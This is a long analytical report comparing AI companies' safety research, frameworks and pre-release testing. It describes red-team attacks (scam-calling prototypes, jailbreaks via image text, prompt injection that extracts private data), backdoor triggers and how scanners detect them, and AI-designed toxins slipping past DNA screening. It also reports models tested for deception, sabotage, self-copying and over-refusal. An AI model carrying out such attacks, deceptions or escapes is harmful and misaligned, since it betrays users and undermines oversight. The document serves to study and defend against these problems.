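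These are anonymous claims from people who may have left unhappily. They are more credible because the Future of Life Institute concluded a few months later that xAI had no meaningful safety team. But the Institute relied mostly on public information, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that xAI didn't answer the Institute's survey. Staff have continued to leave. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had left since SpaceX bought the company, and that some had gone to Meta.

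Musk replied to the reports by saying that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). Spreading responsibility across a company could in principle make its products safer, because the engineers who build a system know it best. But this approach is unlikely to lead to much research, since engineers whose main job is to ship the next version of Grok have little time to run experiments and write them up.

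### Truth-seeking as a safety plan

Musk had offered a different approach to alignment when he launched xAI in July 2023. He said the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He expected such an AI to want to understand the universe and to keep humanity around because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He thought teaching a model a particular morality was riskier, because the model might end up with the opposite values.

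The writer Scott Alexander replied that month in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*. He argued that nobody yet knew how to reliably give an AI system a chosen goal, so choosing curiosity would leave the technical problem unsolved. He added that even if xAI succeeded, a curious AI might not treat people well. It might experiment on them, as scientists do on mice they find interesting, or it might find something else more interesting than people.

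Researchers could test part of Musk's claim by training one model to value accuracy and curiosity above all and another in the usual way, then comparing how often each deceives its users or resists correction. OpenAI's study of beneficial traits used a similar design. xAI has published no such experiment, so its main argument that its approach is safe depends on Musk's reasoning.

Employees of competing companies openly criticized xAI's safety practices in July 2025. That month Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and praised Hitler. xAI released Grok 4 a day later without a model card. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He also objected to Grok's new animated companions, which he thought would encourage emotional dependence. Samuel Marks of Anthropic acknowledged that his own company, OpenAI and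 Google had problems with their releases, but said they at least tested for danger and published something about the results.

xAI apologised for Grok's posts and blamed a change to the instructions that surround the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours. Hendrycks said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not released the results. The company published a model card in August. Barak and Marks worked for competitors, as Barak himself pointed out, but anyone could check their complaint about the missing document.

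xAI was not behind on everything that summer. AI Lab Watch gave it 28% for sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities, compared with 35% for Anthropic, 13% for Google DeepMind and nothing for Meta. Musk had also supported California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal for safety rules that Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed. A founder who fears AI may prefer to ask governments for rules, which would also bind his competitors, rather than pay for research. His own company became less constrained that year, however. In May 2024 xAI ended its legal status as a benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider society as well as profit.

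xAI's age alone cannot explain why it has no papers. Anthropic had seven items on the Institute's list for 2023, two years after its founding, while xAI had none almost three years after its launch. Anthropic's founders included people who had already done safety research at OpenAI and wanted to continue it, whereas Musk hired a team to build a competitive model quickly. His theory of truth-seeking gave him a reason to consider this safety work.

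Leaders' fear of extinction therefore does not explain why Meta has published more than xAI, and neither do ties to effective altruism, which are stronger at xAI. Unlike xAI, Meta had a large research organisation whose staff expected to publish.

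## What safety research do Microsoft and Amazon publish?

Most of the safety research that Microsoft and Amazon publish aims to make AI products secure and reliable enough to sell. Microsoft has published a few studies that deal directly with extreme risks, including one on AI-designed toxins and one on models with hidden triggers. Amazon's closest equivalent is research on training models to refuse harmful requests. Both companies also sell models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they leave much of the work on extreme risks to those developers.

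### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft created its AI Red Team in 2018 to attack the company's AI systems and report weaknesses for product teams to fix. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations on over 100 products up to October 2024.

The team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. In one operation, it tested whether a leading language model could run phone scams. Testers assured the model that no users would be harmed, gave it a list of persuasion techniques and connected it to software that converts speech to text and back. The resulting prototype could hold a fraudulent conversation by itself, though the paper gives no figures on how persuasive it was.

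Other operations looked for failures that can happen without an attacker. Testers posed as distressed users in conversations with chatbots, and some of these users mentioned self-harm. Testers also gave an image generator prompts about people such as secretaries and bosses, ran each prompt 50 times, and recorded the genders of the people it drew.

Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. One model that could read images usually refused when testers typed a request for illegal content, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on a picture. Among Microsoft's small Phi-3 models, the larger ones followed instructions better, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

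These lessons are useful to anyone who tests AI products, but the paper is closer to a collection of case studies than an experiment. It rarely includes attack success rates, so readers cannot tell whether Microsoft's products became safer over the period.

The team also built PyRIT, a free tool that automates much of this testing. A tester gives it a goal, such as getting a chatbot to write malware. PyRIT can then reword or encode the request, try different attack strategies over several turns and use another model to score the replies. Automatic scoring works for simple questions such as whether a reply contains hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they asked human experts to judge.

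The team also doubts that technical advances alone can make AI safe. It borrows an aim from computer security: make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. This works well against fraud, because fraudsters want money and companies can repair a weakness after the first few losses. It works much less well against a biological attack, since the attacker may not care about money and the first success could be a disaster. The team does list deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities it doesn't yet know how to test for.

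### Prompt injection and hidden backdoors

Microsoft sells assistants that read people's email and documents, so it has a strong reason to study prompt injection. In one operation, its red team injected instructions in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions. A second injection made the application write a script that ran those functions, and the testers used it to extract private data.

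Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a defence called spotlighting in 2024. One version replaces every space in an untrusted document with an unusual character and tells the model never to obey text marked this way. In their experiments, spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on task performance. But an attacker who knows about the defence can try to get round it. Microsoft later ran a public contest in which 839 people submitted about 208,000 different attacks on a simulated email assistant, partly to collect attacks from people who adapt to defences.

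Another Microsoft study from 2024, *Are You Still on Track?* by Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, looks inside the model instead. The researchers record the model's activations after it reads the user's request, *a*₁, and again after it reads a document, *a*₂. They then calculate

score = *w* · (*a*₂ − *a*₁) + *b*

where *w* and *b* come from training on examples. A high score suggests that the document has given the model a new task. The method detected almost all the attacks in a test set and also worked on jailbreaks, which were not in its training data. Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks, which appeared two years later, also apply small classifiers to activations.

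A backdoor is hard to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Someone who tampers with a model's training could make it write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. Researchers at Anthropic had shown that standard safety training can leave such backdoors in place. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for triggers without requiring its users to know what they are or what they do.

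Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains the three weaknesses of backdoored models that the scanner relies on. Such models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. If a tester prompts one with the special markers that normally separate turns in a chat, it may repeat some of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts this text and searches it for suspicious strings.

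It then tests each string. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it also makes the output much more predictable. Researchers measure unpredictability as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th possible next word. *H* is 3 when eight words are equally likely and falls to 0 when the trigger makes one word certain.

The third weakness is that part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact text. But an approximate trigger doesn't always work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different search method, tested on a public model whose trigger was the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars. The search found phrases with a similar meaning, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the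 backdoor.

Microsoft's team tested its backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that produce a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that had learned to write insecure code, a harder case because the output varies.

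Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about ten clean ones and have an 88% chance of catching the one with the backdoor, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

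The scanner needs access to a model's weights, so customers cannot use it on closed models such as Claude. It is also designed to detect sabotage by outsiders. A model that became deceptive through ordinary training would have no poisoned examples to repeat and perhaps no trigger phrase. Microsoft hosts open models from many other developers on its cloud, so it has a business reason to check them for tampering.

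### Screening orders for dangerous DNA

One of Microsoft's most important studies of extreme risk is about biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. AI protein-design tools can rewrite a toxin's sequence so that the software doesn't recognize it, but the new sequence might still produce a working toxin.

Before a workshop in October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to investigate whether AI-generated codes for toxins could pass DNA companies' screening. With Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize for protein design, he used AI to generate alternative codes for the poison ricin. They sent the codes to four DNA companies, and nearly all the potentially harmful ones passed screening, according to The Tech (2025). At the workshop, a biosecurity official from the US National Security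 Council suggested that they not distribute their paper.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* two years later. They tested the screening software that DNA companies use and then worked with its developers to fix it. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the software did not catch them consistently, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. After the repairs, it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

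The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been toxic. The repair works best for altered versions of known toxins. Recognising a dangerous protein that AI has designed from scratch will be harder, according to comments collected by the Science Media Centre.

This study is better evidence of Microsoft's motives than the company's work on prompt injection, because Microsoft doesn't sell DNA screening and had no obvious buyer for the result. Its origins also seem to owe little to effective altruism, since Horvitz organised a meeting of AI researchers on the technology's long-term risks in 2009, before the movement had its name.

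But only two of the paper's 12 authors, Wittmann and Horvitz, work at Microsoft, so the method that Strauss and colleagues use for joint papers would give the company a sixth of the credit. Tessa Alexanian, the second author, works for a biosecurity non-profit that grew out of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Writing a paper with her doesn't count as a tie under this report's rules, but it shows that Microsoft drew on expertise that effective altruists have helped to fund.

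### Suleyman's superintelligence team

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI used to bar it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all tasks) on its own. The agreement also limited the size of the models Microsoft could train, according to Fortune (2025). These restrictions partly explain why the company had no frontier models of its own to study, but it could still have done alignment research on small models, as it did for the backdoor scanner.

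After the two companies renegotiated, Mustafa Suleyman announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that the team includes Karén Simonyan, Microsoft AI's chief scientist. Suleyman told Semafor that simply accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission", and *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the team will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

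In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) distinguishes containment, which means securing and controlling a system, from alignment, which he describes as making it care enough about people not to harm them. He thinks developers would have to keep doing both for as long as a system kept improving itself, and writes that nobody he has met, including safety researchers, has a reassuring answer for how to guarantee this.

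He proposes avoiding part of the problem by building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, and restricting how much they can do on their own. His example is a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while human doctors diagnosed about 20% at most. A system that only suggests diagnoses has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe than one that can run software, spend money and design its own successor.

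A company may not be able to build expert systems without first building a general one. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, for example, is a base model, which companies can adapt for many purposes. Microsoft could limit what the finished products do, but the base model might already have the dangerous abilities, and anyone who stole it could ignore those limits.

Suleyman acknowledges that developers who take fewer precautions may move faster, and he calls for companies and governments to coordinate. His essay describes no experiments or technical method for containment or alignment. The team has since announced several models, but it is unclear whether it has published any research on either problem. Such research could easily have appeared under its members' names or in a model's technical report without attracting much attention.

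### Amazon's work on safe answers

Amazon has published a good deal on how models should respond to potentially harmful requests. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Tharindu Kumarage, Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tried to teach models to reason about safety rules before answering. Writing such reasoning by hand is slow, so they had a group of AI agents write the training examples.

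One agent first lists what a user might want from a request, including unstated aims. Several agents then take turns extending and correcting a written chain of reasoning, checking it against a set of safety policies. A final agent removes repetition and any reasoning that is deceptive or breaks the policies. The researchers trained two open models, Mixtral and Qwen, on the results.

The share of safe responses to jailbreak attempts rose from 51% to 94% for Mixtral and from 73% to 95% for Qwen. Both models also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded alarming. Qwen's score on a general knowledge test fell from 76% to 61%, a large loss for a company that wants to sell a useful assistant. The score fell further, to 56%, when the researchers trained Qwen on ordinary answers without the reasoning, so the reasoning probably did not cause the drop.

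Amazon also studies excessive refusals, which annoy customers. *FalseReject* (2025) collects about 16,000 requests that seem dangerous but aren't, with answers that explain the difference. Amazon's *LUME* (2025) tests unlearning, but its examples are stories and personal details, so it is mainly relevant to copyright and privacy.

AWS also sells guardrails, filters that check what goes into a model and what comes out. The most unusual of these uses automated reasoning, a branch of computer science that proves statements from rules. A company uploads a policy and a language model translates it into logic. A shop might accept returns within 30 days unless the item was made to order, which becomes

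return allowed ⇔ (*d* ≤ 30) and not *m*

where *d* is the number of days since the sale and *m* is true for an item made to order. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that she can return an engraved ring after 20 days. The system translates her case into *d* = 20 and *m* = true, and a program then proves that the chatbot's answer contradicts the policy.

A proof that an answer is correct is reliable only if the answer was translated accurately into formal logic. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon have a model translate each statement several times and check that the translations mean the same thing. They report over 99% soundness, which means that when the system marks an answer as valid, it is almost always right. A system can achieve this by leaving doubtful cases undecided, so the figure doesn't measure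 how many correct answers it can confirm.

Proofs might eventually help with extreme risks too. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Stuart Russell and colleagues argued that developers should prove that powerful AI systems meet a precise safety specification. Amazon has unusual expertise in such proofs, because AWS has used them for years to check its cloud software. But specifying every way an AI system must not harm people is much harder than specifying a shop's returns policy, and Amazon didn't attempt it in its study.

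### A coding contest and money for universities

Amazon also pays universities to work on safety. For the first Nova AI Challenge, which ended in 2025, ten university teams received $250,000 each. Five built coding assistants on a model that Amazon supplied, and the other five built programs that conversed with the assistants and tried to make them write insecure code or help with hacking. The assistants also had to remain useful, so they couldn't just refuse every request.

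A team from the University of Illinois won the defending side and one from Purdue University won the attacking side, and each received another $250,000. *PurpCode* (2025) describes how the Illinois team first taught its assistant to refer to written security rules, then rewarded it for producing safe code and answering legitimate questions. The contest produced public research, though the universities deserve much of the credit.

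Amazon's older academic funding had less to do with extreme risks. In 2019, Amazon agreed to contribute up to $10 million to a joint programme with the US National Science Foundation on fairness in AI. More recently, AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits to the Alignment Project, the British-led fund that OpenAI gave $7.5 million. The credits are direct support for alignment research from a company with no documented ties to effective altruism. They cost Amazon less than the same amount in cash because it already owns the computers.

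Microsoft joined the Alignment Project's backers in 2026. That July it started the External Red Team Alliance, which works with outside researchers. One member, New York University's Alignment Research Group, received $25,000 for research on the longer-term effects of highly capable AI, according to NYU (2026). The group's leader, Sam Bowman, also does alignment research at Anthropic, so some of Microsoft's money supports people close to a developer with many ties to effective altruism. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is 300 times as large as this gift.

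### Which papers concern extreme risks?

The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for stricter regulation, complained in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* that much of Microsoft's "responsible AI" research was ordinary quality control. Its examples included an Excel add-in that helps users assess code written by AI. The way Microsoft organises its research can also make safety work hard to separate from other work. Its AI Frontiers lab works on capability, efficiency and safety together, according to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

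The table below sorts the publications discussed here by one possible rule, the Future of Life Institute's. The rule excludes work on capabilities and on models' false statements.

| Publication | Company | Extreme-risk research? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team lessons | Microsoft | Borderline | Mostly about product failures, but includes a test of automated scams |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Borderline | Can test for dangerous abilities, but has many ordinary uses |
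| Spotlighting | Microsoft | Borderline | Stops attackers from hijacking AI systems, mainly for theft and fraud |
| *Are You Still on Track?* | Microsoft | Yes | Uses a model's activations to detect that it has left its task |
| Backdoor scanner | Microsoft | Yes | Looks for hidden harmful behaviour |
| DNA screening study | Microsoft | Yes | Reduces the risk of a biological attack |
| Suleyman's essay | Microsoft | No | States aims but reports no research |
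| *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* | Amazon | Borderline | Makes jailbreaks harder, but covers many minor harms |
| *FalseReject* | Amazon | No | Aims to reduce unnecessary refusals |
| *LUME* | Amazon | No | Removes private or copyrighted text, not dangerous knowledge |
| Automated reasoning study | Amazon | No | Detects false statements |
| Nova AI Challenge | Amazon | Borderline | Covers help with hacking as well as ordinary coding mistakes |

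The table lists three clear cases and three borderline ones for Microsoft, and no clear cases and two borderline ones for Amazon. It is a selection of well-known work, and each company has published far more, so these numbers cannot fill the gaps for Microsoft and Amazon in the Institute's count. The table omits *PurpCode* because its authors worked mainly at a university.

Borderline cases would need to be treated the same way at every company. If the Institute counted LlamaFirewall, Meta's defence for AI agents, it should probably count spotlighting too. The DNA study clearly fits the wording of the rule, but the compilers might have left it out because they mostly ignored work with outside researchers.

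Even this small sample shows that Microsoft does some extreme-risk research, so its count should be above zero, unlike xAI's. Whether Amazon's count should be above zero depends on the borderline cases and on papers that nobody has sorted. Amazon's reports on the dangerous capabilities of its Nova models might also qualify, unless the Institute treated them as model cards.

### What the two companies leave to their partners

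Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and agreed the next month to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had pledged $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, to be paid in stages, and agreed to invest in OpenAI in 2026. Both companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

OpenAI and Anthropic train these models, decide how they should behave and do most of the published testing for dangerous abilities. A distributor can repeat some of the tests and add filters, but duplicating everything would be expensive. A distributor also has little reason to publish research on how to align a model that another company trains.

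Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed frontier models before release, according to a Microsoft document summarised in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft initially denied this, then confirmed that it had run small tests before the board reviewed them.

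Microsoft's red team also examines some of the models the company sells. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Microsoft said the team had found it to be among OpenAI's safest models. Customers largely had to trust Microsoft on this, and the company stood to earn money from the model.

PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety* reported that in June 2025 Microsoft planned to add safety to its public ranking of the models on its cloud, which include models from OpenAI and xAI. According to the *Financial Times*, the ranking would use Microsoft's own test for hate speech and the Center for AI Safety's test of weapons-related knowledge. The ranking could put commercial pressure on developers such as xAI even if Microsoft published no new research. It would also rely on a test built by an organisation that received most of its money through Open Philanthropy.

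Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced joint work with the American and British institutes that test AI models. Microsoft argues that tests for risks to national security and large-scale public safety have to involve governments, which have expertise that companies lack. That is reasonable for questions that involve classified knowledge of weapons, but it applies less to interpretability or deception, which Microsoft could study without secret information.

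The companies share other work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft founded with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members have agreed to tell one another about threats and weaknesses in their models, but they do not publish most of this information.

Amazon and Anthropic divide the work more simply. Anthropic trains Claude, while Amazon runs the computers and sells guardrails that customers can add to the model. AWS tells customers of its Bedrock service that model developers cannot see their prompts or the answers. This protects trade secrets, but it also means Anthropic relies largely on Amazon to notice if a Bedrock customer uses Claude to plan an attack.

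Amazon has no such partner for Ergo, its own open-weight model. Anyone who downloads Ergo can run it without Amazon's guardrails or monitoring, so its safety depends much more on how Amazon trained it.

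## Do safety frameworks and pre-release tests show the same gap?

The gap is much smaller in safety frameworks than in research papers. All seven developers have published a framework, and Meta's and Microsoft's contain the same basic parts as Anthropic's. The companies differ more in their tests of new models, where the developers with many ties to effective altruism are ahead of Meta, and Meta is ahead of xAI.

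### How the idea spread

Safety frameworks started among people with ties to effective altruism. When METR proposed the idea in 2023, it was part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had received grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had advised Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI. The proposal suited people who disagreed about how soon dangerous AI would arrive, because a company only had to say what it would do if a test found a dangerous ability.

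Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's first comparison of the frameworks, in August 2024, covered only three.

Governments then took up the idea. All seven developers were among the companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, with Google signing for its AI laboratory. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could do so.

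Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, about 17 months after Anthropic published its own. xAI published a draft the same month and promised a final version within three months but took six. Companies with few ties to effective altruism adopted a policy that people close to the movement had designed, but only after promising governments they would.

The later frameworks borrow heavily from the earlier ones. Microsoft, for example, rates a model as high-risk if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon of mass destruction to someone with an education in science or engineering. Anthropic had already set almost the same threshold. OpenAI's equivalent is meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training, compared with what that person could have done with the tools available in 2021.

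In December 2025, METR checked the policies for nine common elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, and conditions for halting a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had all nine. Amazon had eight, lacking conditions for halting development. xAI had six. It also lacked conditions for halting development, as well as a schedule for testing and any stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

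Two of the low-tie developers match the high-tie group on this checklist, but a vague promise counts as much as a precise one. For instance, METR credits xAI with provisions on accountability, while the Future of Life Institute could not find out who at xAI decides whether to release a model.

### What the frameworks require

For five of the developers, the table below gives the versions that the Institute examined in June 2026. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon describe the frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison.

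| Developer | Risks covered | Thresholds | If a model crosses one | Who decides | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (two documents, March and April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; sabotage; automated AI research | Mostly descriptions of abilities | Stronger safeguards and a published account of the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, about once a year, on procedure only |
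| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "High" and "critical" levels | Safeguards before release at "high", and during development at "critical" | Company leaders, advised by a safety group; a board committee can reverse them | Of security controls only |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert levels | Tighter security and a written case that release is safe | An unnamed "governance function" | None described |
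| Meta (April 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | "Moderate", "high" and "critical" risk | Safeguards that reduce the remaining risk before release | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | None described |
| xAI (August 2025) | Malicious use; loss of control | Scores on particular tests | No fixed consequence | Nobody named | None described |
| Microsoft | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Four levels, from "low" to "critical" | Safeguards, or a halt to release or development | Executives responsible for AI governance | Not assessed |
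| Amazon | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; automated AI research | "Critical capability thresholds" | Safeguards, or a halt to release | Senior leadership | Not assessed |

The companies define a catastrophe differently, and the lowest thresholds don't all come from the high-tie group. xAI counts any event that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In one document, Anthropic uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much like the figures in California's law. In the other, it reserves "catastrophic" for far worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence.

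xAI also comes closest to the measurable thresholds that the Institute recommends to Meta and the three high-tie developers. Its criteria for release are that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lies in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, the test of lying under pressure. These numbers are easy to check, but the second is very lenient. Both also describe how a model behaves with its safeguards on, so they give little warning of what it could do if someone removed them.

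A failed test doesn't necessarily prevent a release either. xAI reserves the right to release a model if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks that a test identified, so the Institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". Google DeepMind mostly describes its thresholds in words rather than numbers, but it ties each critical level to a grade of protection against theft. For example, a model that could automate AI research requires much stronger security than one that helps with cyberattacks.

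No company in the table gives an outsider the power to stop a release. Anthropic's outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures, so it could approve a poor decision that Anthropic had documented correctly. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves each model and also runs the organisation that builds it. OpenAI's board committee can overrule the company's leaders, which is a stronger check than Meta or xAI describes, but its members are OpenAI directors.

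Frameworks also work less well for open-weight models. Mistral, a French developer that came last in the index, complained to Axios that the Institute's approach penalises open models, because businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. But a malicious user can remove such controls just as easily. Meta's framework accounts for this by requiring safeguards for open models to withstand retraining. Amazon faces the same problem with Ergo.

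### The index's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks separately from risk assessment, meaning the tests a company has run on its main model. Grades for the previous edition come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Developer | Frameworks, December 2025 | Frameworks, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
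| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ | D | D | D- |

In July 2026 Meta's framework was graded only a third of a grade below Google DeepMind's, a smaller gap than the one between Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's. The reviewers praised Meta's analysis of how a catastrophe might happen. They thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate, partly because Meta doesn't publish the test scores that would count as dangerous. They also noted that Meta's board has no specified power over releases.

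Anthropic received the highest grade for its detailed definitions, its risk levels and its outside review. OpenAI lost credit because its leaders can overrule its safety advisers. Google DeepMind lost credit because it doesn't make clear who makes the final decision. xAI received some credit for its thresholds but very little for governance.

The difference in risk assessment is larger. On the Institute's scale, a C+ is worth about 2.3 points, a D+ about 1.3 and a D- about 0.7, so Meta was one point behind all three high-tie developers. In December 2025 it had been two points behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The gap halved more because their grades fell than because Meta's rose.

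Small changes between editions may not mean much, because the panel had a new member in 2026, not every reviewer graded every domain, and the companies had released different models. Axios also notes that several reviewers are prominent advocates who share the Institute's worries about advanced AI. They may favour companies that use their vocabulary. But they also criticised the leading companies, and one accused the industry of "safety-washing", or presenting products as safer than rivals' when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

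### Three models compared

Meta's safety report on Muse Spark is by far the most complete test document from the low-tie group. The table compares it with the equivalent documents for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1, the models the Institute based its 2026 grades on. All three companies have since released newer models.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Muse Spark | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic could not confidently rule out serious help with known weapons | High risk before safeguards; moderate or lower after them | Similar to Grok 4; no risk level given |
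| Cyberattacks | Similar to Opus 4.6 | Moderate risk | Similar to other frontier models, well below human experts |
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold | Too limited to speed up AI development dangerously | Not tested |
| Deception and misalignment | Risk "very low", but higher than for models before Mythos Preview | Moderate risk or lower | Deception and manipulation both increased |
| Named outside testers | UK AI Security Institute | Eight organisations | None |

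Meta tested Muse Spark on scientific knowledge with both peaceful and military uses, on correcting mistakes in laboratory work, and on computational biology tasks using software tools. The model did well enough that Meta could not rule out it contributing substantially to a chemical or biological attack. Meta therefore added safeguards, including refusals on dangerous subjects, and judged the model safe enough to release with them. This is how a framework is supposed to work, but outsiders cannot check the judgement against a fixed standard because Meta has disclosed no performance threshold for biology or chemistry.

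For cyberattacks, Meta gave the model a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system full of hacking tools. It counted some tasks as solved if the model succeeded in any of up to 30 attempts. Repeated attempts matter because a real attacker can also try again. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

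A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. A developer that reports only the first attempt can make the same model look much less dangerous. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta also tested versions of the model that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model could answer.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests for manipulation, such as influence campaigns before an election, but Meta did not, and the Institute's reviewers noted the omission. Meta did test for misalignment, under the heading of loss of control. These tests included whether the model would sabotage AI research or try to copy itself out of the company's computers, and Meta rated the risk as moderate or lower.

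The tests of Grok 4.1 were much less extensive. The Institute cites three pages of xAI's model card for them, compared with more than 50 pages of Meta's report. xAI tested the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry, its ability to correct faulty laboratory instructions, its hacking skills, and its tendency toward lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It compared the scores with those of other models but assigned no risk level. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 deceived more than its predecessor, but did not report what it did about this.

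Several of these tests came from organisations close to the effective altruism movement, so the movement did influence how xAI tested its models. The Center for AI Safety helped to build MASK and the test of weapons-related knowledge that xAI used. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, helped xAI write its restricted questions. But running a ready-made test takes little effort, and xAI did little of the harder work of finding out what Grok could do with better tools or more attempts.

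Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.7 involved more expert judgement. Nine biologists and two chemists tried to get the model to help with weapons. They found it good at bringing together published research but weak at anything new, and too confident that difficult steps would work. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its higher threshold, for help in creating novel weapons. The company kept strong safeguards because it could not be sure the model also fell short of the lower one.

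Opus 4.7 also solved 96% of a set of hacking challenges on the first attempt. Anthropic acknowledged that models now do so well on such challenges that the scores no longer distinguish between them. The company had experimented with training the model to be worse at hacking, which is unusual, since most companies rely on refusals and filters to prevent misuse. The UK AI Security Institute had the model attack a simulated company network in an exercise that would take a person more than ten hours. The model completed about five hours' worth of that work.

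For automated AI research, Anthropic relied more on opinion. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judged from the company's daily use of Claude that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress and did not find one. Both are useful evidence, but outsiders cannot repeat the officer's assessment. xAI reported no evidence on this risk.

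### Amazon and Microsoft

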